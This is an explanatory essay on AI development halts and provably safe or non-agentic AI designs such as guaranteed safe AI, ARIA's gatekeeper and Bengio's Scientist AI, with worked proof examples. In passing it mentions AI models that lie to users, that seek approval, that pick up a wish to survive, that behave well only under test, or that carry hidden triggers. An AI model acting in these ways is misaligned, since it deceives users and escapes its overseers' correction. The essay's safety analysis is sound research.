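# Provably safe and non-agentic AI as what a development halt would build

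## What is a halt meant to make time for?

A halt to AI development is an agreed and enforced stop, across countries, to building more capable general-purpose AI. Advocates want it to apply to frontier models, the most capable models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They fear that developers will otherwise reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. Under a halt, people could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a stronger successor. Some advocates also propose that researchers use the time to build a different kind of AI, either one that acts only when a proof shows the risk to be low, or one that predicts and explains but has no goals.

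*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of a halt from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Under its treaty text, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computing power of training runs and bans some research. The team wants the halt to be able to last decades, which only a rule that binds everyone would allow. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China stopped together but did not enforce the rule on anyone else, the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

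A halt that long needs an exit condition, a statement of what must be true before it may end. Without one, governments cannot tell whether a halt has achieved its purpose or merely lost support. It may well lose support. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might not last as long as it should, and that leaders could one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The draft's voting rules make a clear exit condition even more valuable. The council would start with two members, the US and China, and decide by consensus, so either could veto a change to the training limits and keep them in place for as long as it liked. To lift the limits, both would have to accept the same evidence, which two rivals are unlikely to do unless they have agreed beforehand what it should be.

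### Ways to spend the years

Much of the argument for a halt concerns ordinary AI, the frontier models that companies train and deploy by today's methods, without quantitative guarantees. The work still to be done on these models is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. Scher and colleagues base their case for a long halt on how little of this anyone could do in 2025. Developers produce a model's behaviour through an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and no one can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them. Users could still fairly easily talk frontier models into producing what developers had tried to prevent, and the models sometimes lied to users despite the developers' best efforts.

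A much shorter halt might be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself. OpenAI once gave a team that goal, and Anthropic has a team working on it. Scher and colleagues doubt the plan on two grounds. First, early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it would already be dangerous. Second, the researchers would need either AI assistants they could trust or a way to get useful work out of ones they couldn't, and good reason to believe they had one or the other. These arguments show that the plan is a gamble, and Scher and colleagues claim no more than that. They grant that it might work, and that a five-year halt might cut the risk substantially. Their figure of "decades" allows for a problem of unknown size and isn't based on an estimate of the work involved.

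Other advocates would use the time to enhance human abilities, so that more capable people can work on the problem later. A third group would avoid the problem by having researchers build AI that requires less trust, rather than learn to trust ordinary AI. Their two proposed designs depend on a few ideas that need explaining first.

### Agents, predictors and proofs

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. If someone asks it to arrange a holiday, for example, it might look up flights, pay for one, find one hotel full and book another, without anyone approving the steps in between. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, makes this lack of supervision part of its definition, in which an agent plans and acts "with little to no human oversight".

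An agent may acquire goals that nobody gave it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, explained how in an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, and Bengio thinks the model picks up the human wish to survive in the process. They then reward it for getting results, which encourages it to do whatever works, including things its users would object to.

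A non-agentic system answers questions but does not select its answers for their effects on the world. Wiblin's example is a weather model, which might forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain regardless of whether the forecast keeps people away from the beach. A chatbot trained to win approval also answers questions, but it does not qualify because it selects its answers partly for their effect on the user. Bengio counts that as a hidden goal.

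His alternative is Scientist AI, a system whose core, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. The statement could be "this action will cause serious harm". The Predictor would serve as a guardrail when attached to somebody else's agent, withholding any answer or action whose predicted harm is too high. Bengio was already recommending that use a year before the interview, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), and he has since extended the design so that the Predictor can also drive an agent of its own.

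The other design relies on mathematical proof about a program. A tester can try a million wrong passwords on a login program, see every one fail, and still not be certain that the next will. A proof starts from the text of the program and the rules of logic, and shows that no input will open the computer without valid credentials. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) uses this requirement as an example of one that is easy to state exactly. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, favor proofs because they are easy to check, however hard they were to find. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) says the checking procedure in his recent work is 300 lines of Python. Someone who trusts that code can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust.

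A proof covers only what someone has described mathematically. The password proof holds for the program, but it doesn't cover an employee sticking the password to the edge of the screen. To prove anything about harm to people, researchers have to describe the system's surroundings too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the designs that attempt this "guaranteed safe AI". Developers deploy such a system only with a checked proof that it meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of harm.

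The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI, gives the deployment rule in one line in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024). Written out in symbols, with C for the conditions in which the system starts work and I for a large, possibly infinite, family of plausible ones, it comes to this:

for every C in I: P(things go unsafe | AI system, C) ≤ p% → deploy

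The weight lies on "for every". A test campaign samples some starting conditions, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend so strict a standard by comparing AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell down within the decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. AI developers still rely on testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI and others examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. The comparison makes the AI problem look a little easier than it is, because bridge engineers could draw on a settled science of mechanics, whereas nobody has an equivalent for predicting what an AI's actions will do to a hospital or an economy.

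### What the proposals would have people build

Proposals for a halt mostly do not mention these designs, though one would expect them to if the designs were what a halt is for.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the briefest of the proposals. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed it. As Scher and colleagues report, it calls for a ban on superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". It sets no number of years and mentions no kind of AI to build instead. People who disagree about nearly everything else can sign a text like that, but it gives no measure for either condition, such as how many scientists would have to dissent before there was no consensus.

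The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that governments might judge this point to have been reached when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place, and a single project under global monitoring is taking development forward with due caution. Leaders might want to add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

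During the halt, researchers could build the track record on this list only with systems weak enough for the treaty to permit. Yet the same authors argue that far tougher alignment problems will probably appear only in much more capable systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. A long run of success with permitted systems might therefore be weak evidence about the systems allowed after the halt. Proof has some appeal here because a proof about a new system does not depend on how well earlier systems behaved, though its world model still might. But the main text of the MIRI draft mentions neither guaranteed safe AI nor non-agentic AI. The draft would let developers keep making narrow, application-specific products such as self-driving cars, and the halt would end with superintelligence that somebody has learned to align.

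*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a lesser-known post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does include a numerical limit in its proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Current AI and narrow AI would remain unrestricted. A lab could build more general AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of the model was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year (one chance in 50,000), which the post gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. Because the limit applies to each model, fifty models that each just met it could together carry a risk of up to 0.1 per cent a year, so a treaty would also need a rule for the total risk.

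The larger obstacle is that no lab can produce such a figure for a frontier model. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testing can find examples of bad behaviour, but finding none does not yield a trustworthy probability. A government that adopted the numerical condition would in effect be asking for what guaranteed safe AI is meant to provide, even though the treaty would leave the choice of method to the labs.

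*A Narrow Path* comes closer to naming what a halt should produce. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it in 2024 and counts it as groundwork for its later campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*. *A Narrow Path* has three phases. Countries first pass laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. They then build international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry. Only after that do scientists work on the foundations for what the paper calls transformative AI under human control. Its summary names two of these foundations, a science of measuring intelligence and "safe-by-design AI engineering". The second would cover guaranteed safe AI, but also other approaches, and the summary does not specify which it means. The summary also gives no test for when the third phase has succeeded, so the plan has a minimum duration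 but no condition for ending. The Statement on Superintelligence does set such conditions, though it gives no duration.

In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) also wants a different kind of AI from the usual one. He begins with the narrow systems of the past decade, which beat people at Go or at recognising speech, and he thinks humanity should choose not to go from there to superhuman general-purpose AI. In 2025 he retitled the essay *Keep the Future Human*, with a subtitle that now ends "and What We Should Build Instead". Both titles describe a choice about which AI to have rather than a waiting period, whereas the MIRI team treat superintelligence as something to postpone.

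Some people who want more time propose a slowdown rather than a full stop. In July 2026 six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read scenario AI 2027, published a plan for one. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should stretch over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a year-by-year scenario through 2040 in which America makes only good choices. Kokotajlo wants a delay for the same reason halt advocates do, to give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. But the plan would slow the development of superintelligence without preventing it, so it needs a timetable more than an exit condition.

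In an April 2026 interview, Bengio sketched what he called the simplest form of treaty, with three terms for countries that develop advanced AI. They would develop it safely, "maybe using techniques like Scientist AI" or another method that comes with strong assurances. They would not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and they would share the benefits. He imagines a coalition, initially of democracies, whose members verify one another's conduct because they do not trust one another.

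Bengio's treaty is not a halt. It sets no waiting period, and a member that already had a safe method could start building on the day it signed. If nobody had such a method, the first term would stop all members at once, and each could resume once it showed the required assurances. The stop would not bind anyone outside the coalition, whereas the MIRI draft involves China from the first day. The treaty allows Scientist AI as one acceptable means among others but does not require it.

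Tegmark and Omohundro go furthest, arguing that the only way to be sure of controlling AI at human level or beyond is to run it solely as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it obeys its specification. AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, and chips built to a global standard would run nothing else. They compare the policy to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy a regulator before it may sell a drug, except that here the hardware would enforce the requirement.

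The scheme is clearly meant to produce safe AI, but it doesn't include a halt. Its restriction has no start or end date, and works more like a standing rule that each new system passes or fails on its own. The paper does note that whoever controls the chips and the factories that make them could use that control to limit how fast frontier AI advances, which is about as close as it comes to discussing a halt.

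The idea that a halt should exist in order to build provably safe or non-agentic AI largely combines two literatures, and neither contains the whole idea. People who have worked out how a halt would operate are vague about what it should build, while those with a specific design have not called for a halt. Only Tegmark and Omohundro make guaranteed safe AI the thing to build, and Bengio's treaty would accept non-agentic AI by name. *A Narrow Path* and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leave room for one of these designs.

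### Research that did not plan for a halt

Most researchers working on these designs expect ordinary AI to keep improving in the meantime. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, aim for safety guarantees that leave a system competitive with AI that has none. A halt that worked would remove the need to compete. Song and colleagues limited their agenda to technical research and left out policy.

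*Provably Safe AI*, a LessWrong post that shares its title with Tegmark's talk, is more explicit about timing. One commenter points to the background section, which mentions "superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029", and takes the programme to be about keeping AI safe as it grows to that level. Researchers with a deadline two or three years away will favour whatever works soon, and they might choose quite differently if they had 20 years.

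In its 2024 thesis, ARIA explained that so few people worked on quantitative guarantees because most of the field thought the approach would fail, or would take too long and offer too little value compared with simply using frontier models. A halt would give researchers the time they were thought to lack. It would also weaken the objection about value, since the stronger frontier models that make a proven system look poor would not exist. ARIA did not call for a halt, but hoped that a safe path could become an equilibrium that rival powers would keep to out of self-interest.

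ARIA's plans have since moved closer to ordinary AI. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V2* describes an open-source toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" would produce formally verified artifacts faster and at a larger scale than people have managed. As evidence of what agents can now do, it cites Claude Opus 4.6's rebuild of a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. Tegmark and Omohundro relied on much the same idea in 2023, when they wrote that AI would have to find the proofs because people could not do it fast enough.

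Bengio, too, intends to reuse the architectures, data and most of the training methods of today's frontier models, and he told Wiblin that his path will not take a decade. His most urgent request was that companies stop designing the next generation of AI with AI they cannot trust. That is a narrower demand than a halt, because companies could meet it and still train larger models designed by people.

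For someone who wants a halt, these designs have the advantage of not depending on a treaty that may never come, and work on them has already begun. But the plans assume the tools and pace of the AI race, and none of the researchers behind them has published an account of what the same programme would look like without that race.

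## How would a guaranteed safe AI work?

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed how much their research plans had in common. In May 2024, Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors published a position paper on the structure those plans shared. The paper describes a family of designs, and its authors differ on how to build the parts.

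Every design in the family has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the procedure that checks whether the AI system meets the specification. In the paper's notation the AI system is a policy π, a rule that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns its next action. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns what may happen next, with probabilities. The specification ψ gives any pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The verifier V computes that score or puts bounds on it. A system counts as guaranteed safe if

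V(π, m) lies in the permitted range

which might be anything below 0.0001. The condition doesn't depend on how developers made the policy, so π could be a frontier model that nobody understands. It does depend on m. The definition therefore also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overstate those effects where it can.

The world model, m, is separate from any picture of the world the AI system may already have inside it. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's seventeen co-authors, explains why in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People state the specification in the world model's terms and the verifier works from that model, so people need to be able to inspect it. The world model may also be easier to inspect than the AI system. The paper points out that the rules of chess are far simpler than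 a program that plays chess well.

### What testing leaves open

AI companies mostly rely on evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the unsafe answers, and on red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst answers they can. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that launched ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) objects that users can ask questions outside the set. They can also build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which multiplies the situations it may face. Red-teamers can go beyond a fixed list of questions, but they can't try everything either.

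Tests can still produce an estimate of how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. A tester would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that.

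The bigger problem is that the number holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may learn that autonomous cars always give way and start cutting in front of them, and the old mileage is then weak evidence of safety in the new traffic. A powerful AI would make this worse, because its use would change the world it works in. It might also behave well only during tests, if it could tell a test from real use. And a malicious developer could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find.

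Better engineering narrows the gap. If each of two sensors misses an obstacle once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, both will miss it only once in a million times. But the failures may not be independent, since thick fog may blind both sensors at once. The authors accept that methods like this give stronger bounds than AI developers have today. They argue against relying on them because every such bound assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones, which they consider too much to assume for the most dangerous systems. A proof also rests on assumptions, but anyone can read them.

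### Grades of assurance

The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked. The number of levels varies between parts, and higher levels are often harder to reach.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
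| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that fool the system |
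| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Level 6 combined with the search of level 5 |
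| 8 | | | Level 7 with a measure of how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars, whose surroundings they know or control. Nobody could write an accurate enough model of an economy by hand, so a machine would have to learn it from data. Many learning methods produce wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. One remedy is to keep many rival theories and weigh each by how well it fits the evidence, so that disagreements among them show where the predictions are uncertain. Doing this exactly takes far too much computation, so researchers have to approximate it.

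People are especially hard to model. A readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI, and the paper suggests a way to manage without one. The world model could list the things a pedestrian might do, without saying how likely each is, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe whichever of them she does. This handles what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. But someone has to judge what belongs on the list. If it includes everything a pedestrian is physically able to do, she may leap in front of the car at any moment, and the verifier could not show that any moving car is safe.

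A single system can mix levels. Its makers might require level 5 for its sensors and accept a much lower level for the people around it. Even perfect knowledge of physics would leave gaps, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physical laws alone.

Specifications get harder to write as the system's job gets broader. To specify that a chatbot must not give harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what the user does with the advice. A substitute such as the number of complaints is easier to measure and may track harm closely, but once a capable system starts to optimise for it, the system may find ways to reduce complaints while people still get hurt. Sometimes it helps to specify what the whole system must do rather than what each part must do. Nobody can write down what it takes for a camera to recognise a pedestrian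 correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to put in mathematical terms.

The authors say a verifier must reach level 8 or above to give strong guarantees, a threshold that excludes every test AI companies now run. Reaching that level takes highly specialised work, even for simple properties of ordinary software. They hope to hand much of that work to an AI that learns only mathematics and computer science and can act only by sending statements to a program that checks them. Such an AI would know little about the world and have few ways to affect it.

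Tegmark and Omohundro propose rewriting what an AI has learned as verified code, which would remove all or part of the neural network before anyone attempts a proof. Some skills would be lost. In an example from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a physicist can write a program for steering a rocket, but not one for how she recognises her mother. The agenda counts this as a reduction in capability, though people who worry about the network's other abilities may welcome it.

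### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's original plan combined these parts into one workflow. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI agent act only within proven limits, and ARIA hoped it would give AI the quantitative guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The agency has since changed course, but the workflow is still the most detailed account of how a guaranteed safe system might be built. Balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, one of the uses Dalrymple had in mind, serves as an example.

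Developers start with an ordinary frontier model, make several copies and fine-tune each one for a different job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with people affected by the grid and turns their conclusions into a draft specification. Others draft the world model by questioning engineers, reading scientific papers and fitting equations to measurements. The world model describes, for example, how power lines heat up or how demand rises on a cold evening.

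The drafts go into a version control system, which programmers use to record every change to a program. Human experts review each change before it becomes part of the official text. Dalrymple wants to limit the drafting models to roughly human ability, while the AI that searches for proofs and the AI that will run the grid may be far more capable than people. This division makes sense because a small program can check a superhuman AI's proof, but only people can judge whether a world model has left something out.

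Developers then train the controller, the AI that will run the grid. Training resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, but also aims for a controller whose behaviour is easy to prove things about. Another copy of the frontier model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification under every starting condition in the world model. If the verifier finds a condition where the controller fails, developers can add it to the training data and try again.

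When the search succeeds, its proof goes to the checker, a small program that has itself been formally verified. If the checker accepts the proof, people still decide whether to go ahead. The controller takes over the grid only if they approve.

The checker would catch a false proof, but it wouldn't catch an error in the world model that the human reviewers missed. Dalrymple calls the audited world model the "root of trust", and every step after the audit relies on it being true. If an AI drafts a model thousands of pages long and leaves out one way for a substation to catch fire, the reviewers have to notice the omission.

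### A specification in one line

The thesis includes a sample specification for such a controller. It requires that

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one possible outcome of all the unknowns, such as a freezing night on which a particular cable fails, and Ω is the set of all such outcomes with their probabilities. S is the place in the world model where the controller goes. The formula uses two runs of the model for each ω, one with the AI in that place and one with a controller that does nothing, and the weather and the broken cable are the same in both.

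V is the set of possible victims, ∃v means "there is at least one v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The expression in the large brackets is true if, with the AI in charge, at least one person comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. E takes the average over all the ways things could turn out, counting 1 when the expression is true and 0 when it is false. This average is the probability of such a harm, and it has to stay below 1 in 10,000.

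The comparison with doing nothing keeps the requirement achievable, because accidents that would happen whoever runs the grid, such as people slipping on ice, don't count against the AI. But if doing nothing means leaving the grid without any control, the second run may end in a blackout that harms thousands of people, and the AI could then harm any of those people without breaking the rule. A fairer baseline for a grid might be the control system it has now.

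The formula also does not account for the scale of harm. An accident that injures one person counts as much as one that kills a million, and lives the AI saves do not offset a life it takes. The formula does not specify a time period either. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 each day, and the days were independent, the risk over a year would be about 3.6 per cent. A regulator would want separate limits for small and large accidents, each with a stated duration.

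"Harmed" still needs a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for what is normal in the circumstances. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Whether a passenger who arrives ten minutes late has been harmed therefore depends on the arrival time somebody entered as normal. They say that applying their definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge". In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple's example of such a term is "Injured", which is narrower but easier to recognise.

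### Proof certificates

A proof certificate is a record that lets a small, trusted program confirm a proof, no matter how the proof was found. For example, if an AI claims that 8,051 is not prime, it can provide the factors 83 and 97 as a certificate. Multiplying them is quicker than repeating the AI's search.

Certificates for physical systems work on the same principle. One kind, a barrier certificate, is a formula that assigns a number to each state of the system. The number is negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever it would be unsafe, and no permitted step can change the number from negative to positive. The checker only has to confirm these facts, so it needn't follow the system through every possible future. Dalrymple wants a common language for many kinds of certificate, so that an AI can use whichever suits the problem.

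Companies might not want to show outsiders how their systems work. The thesis notes that parties who distrust one another could check the same guarantee using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. These proofs take a lot of computation, though the amount needed is falling.

Certificates are easy to check, but it is an open question whether AI can find them for complicated systems. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple would therefore also accept a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a calculation that estimates the risk by random sampling and gets closer to the true value the longer it runs. The checker confirms that the calculation followed the rules and took its random numbers from a public source, so that nobody could have picked numbers that gave a convenient result.

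The revision accepts levels 7 to 9. At level 7, the estimate would be right if the calculation ran forever, but no one can say how far off it is when the calculation stops. A correctly performed calculation might report a risk of 1 in 20,000 when the true risk was 1 in 500. The 2024 framework paper's definition allows guarantees of this kind, although the paper calls for level 8 when it discusses strong guarantees. Anyone writing "guaranteed safe" into a law would have to choose whether to require level 7 or level 8.

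### Checking each action

Proving safety in advance for every situation can take computation that grows exponentially with the number of cases. The thesis describes an alternative that checks each action just before the AI takes it. This method needs a simpler backup controller whose only task is to return the system to a safe state.

Before each action, the verifier has to show that the backup could still recover afterwards. If the verifier shows this in time, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup can still recover at that point because the verifier showed that it could before allowing the previous action. A slow verifier therefore hands control to the backup more often than necessary, which reduces performance but not safety.

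Switching the AI off would often be worse than handing control to a backup. A self-driving car that loses its controller on a motorway endangers everyone near it, so the backup has to pull the car over and stop it. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor whether the surroundings still fit the world model, and let some systems run only for a fixed time before they need a new proof.

### A tank that must not overflow

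A water tank illustrates the whole method. The water must stay at or below level 9. Each minute an AI proposes an inflow u, which would raise the level by u. Rain and leaking valves add a disturbance d, which the engineers believe never exceeds 0.2. The backup shuts off the AI's inflow and drains 0.5 a minute.

The world model is the rule that the next level equals the present level plus u plus d, or the present level minus 0.5 plus d when the backup is running, with d at most 0.2. The specification is that the level never passes 9. Each minute the gate allows the AI's proposal only if

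level + u + 0.2 ≤ 9

and otherwise runs the backup. If the level is 8.5 and the AI proposes 0.3, the sum is exactly 9 and the gate allows it. If the AI proposes 0.4, the sum is 9.1 and the backup runs instead, which brings the level down to 8.2 at most.

This can be proved to always work by induction, which means showing that the tank starts safe and that no minute can take it from safe to unsafe. Suppose the tank starts at or below 9, and consider any later minute that also begins at or below 9.

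- If the gate allows u, the next level is level + u + d. Since d is at most 0.2, this is no more than level + u + 0.2, which the gate has just found to be at most 9.
- If the backup runs, the next level is level − 0.5 + d, which is at most 9 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 8.7.

Either way, the minute ends at or below 9, so the next one also starts at or below 9, and the same argument applies to every minute the tank is in use.

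The proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the AI. The AI could choose its actions expertly, at random or with the aim of flooding the building, and the level would still never pass 9. The guarantee would also hold if someone replaced the AI with a far more powerful one. This is why the approach attracts people who doubt that anyone will learn to read an AI's intentions.

Now suppose the engineers were wrong and the disturbance is really 0.8. The level is 8.5, the AI proposes 0.3, and the gate adds the assumed 0.2, gets 9 and allows it. The water rises to 8.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 9.6, which breaks the limit. The proof is still correct and the gate worked as designed, but the proof only showed that the tank is safe if the disturbance never exceeds 0.2.

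The backup can't repair the damage, because in the next minute it drains 0.5 while 0.8 comes in. The level rises to 9.9, and a minute later to 10.2. The backup relied on the same false assumption as the gate, so both failed together, like the two sensors in the fog.

A monitor might have caught the error in time. At level 5, an inflow of 0.3 should raise the water to 5.5 at most, so a reading of 6.1 would show that the world model was wrong while the tank was barely more than half full. But the engineers would need a better backup as well as a better estimate. The second case of the proof requires the backup to drain at least as much as the largest disturbance can add, and a pump that removes 0.5 can't offset a disturbance of 0.8. Dalrymple and colleagues, in their example of an autonomous car, give the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions. For the tank, that would mean a pump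 that can handle more water than anyone expects.

Allowing for larger disturbances restricts what the AI can do. If the gate allowed for a disturbance of 0.8, it would block any inflow once the tank's level passed 8.2, rather than 8.8 as in the original design. A world model that allowed for every conceivable disaster would leave the AI with almost no permitted actions.

The engineers could also admit that they might be wrong and put a number on it. The framework paper gives a formula for this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least

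(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of a disturbance above 0.2 were one in a million each minute, the formula would guarantee a safe year with a probability of only 59 per cent, because a year has 525,600 minutes. To reach the thesis's 1 in 10,000 for a whole year, the engineers would need to know that the chance was below about one in five billion a minute. The true risk may be much lower than the formula allows, since a disturbance of 0.3 does no harm in a half-empty tank. But engineers can't find ε by proof. They have to get it from measurements of rain and valves, and testing for rare events is as slow here as it is for cars.

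A critic could object that the world is too complicated for this to work outside a tank. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them open to challenge. This is a fair point, and in the tank example an outside inspector could ask where the figure of 0.2 came from. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show the world is predictable enough to model. This seems less convincing, because an AI trying to flood the building needs to find only one plan that works, while the people who write the world model have to allow for every such plan.

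## How far can such proofs reach today?

The best-known proof about a working program is for seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and hardware, and a microkernel does little else. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it.

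The project took about 25 person-years. Roughly 12 of these went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries of proofs. Each line of code needed 27 lines of proof and, even counting only those 12 person-years, about a third of a working day.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's C code always behaves as its formal specification describes, which rules out crashes and unsafe operations. It assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct. Later proofs also cover security, under conditions that the seL4 project lists. For example, components that should be isolated must not have write access to each other, and some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations. If an engineer sets the system up incorrectly, it may be unprotected even though the proof is valid.

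Software also changes after it has been verified. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) reported that the team had kept the proof current for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed. They knew of no other proof of that size with such a record.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against attackers in a programme called HACMS. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and of Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards describe the tests in *The HACMS program* (2017). On the helicopter, professional hackers started with control of one part of the computer that ran ordinary Linux. They could crash that part, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

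The engineers had not verified everything on board. Linux still had its bugs, but the kernel kept it confined. ARIA's gatekeeper design likewise uses a small proven part to contain a large unproven one. Confining Linux is easier, though, because every software route out of its partition passes through the kernel, whereas no gatekeeper has that much control over an AI that gives people advice.

Proof effort has scaled poorly with program size, as the 2026 thesis of the programme that Dalrymple launched at ARIA acknowledges. At seL4's rate, a proof for the 16,000-line toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt would take about 26 person-years, while a human engineer would need at most 17 weeks to write the toolkit.

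### Proofs about neural networks

Proving things about a neural network is harder than proving things about a kernel, because nobody designed the network's individual steps. A network consists of many simple units. A common kind multiplies each input by a learned number, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Consider a network with two such units, whose inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1. It outputs

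max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Say someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each can reach 1, so the method can only show that the sum never exceeds 2, and the proof fails. A slower method considers two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the first unit gives 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. The claim is therefore true, but the quick method's bound is too loose to prove it.

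The number of cases can double with every unit in a network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested a verifier called Reluplex on networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Reluplex still proved useful facts, such as a limit on one of a network's scores whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. But Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

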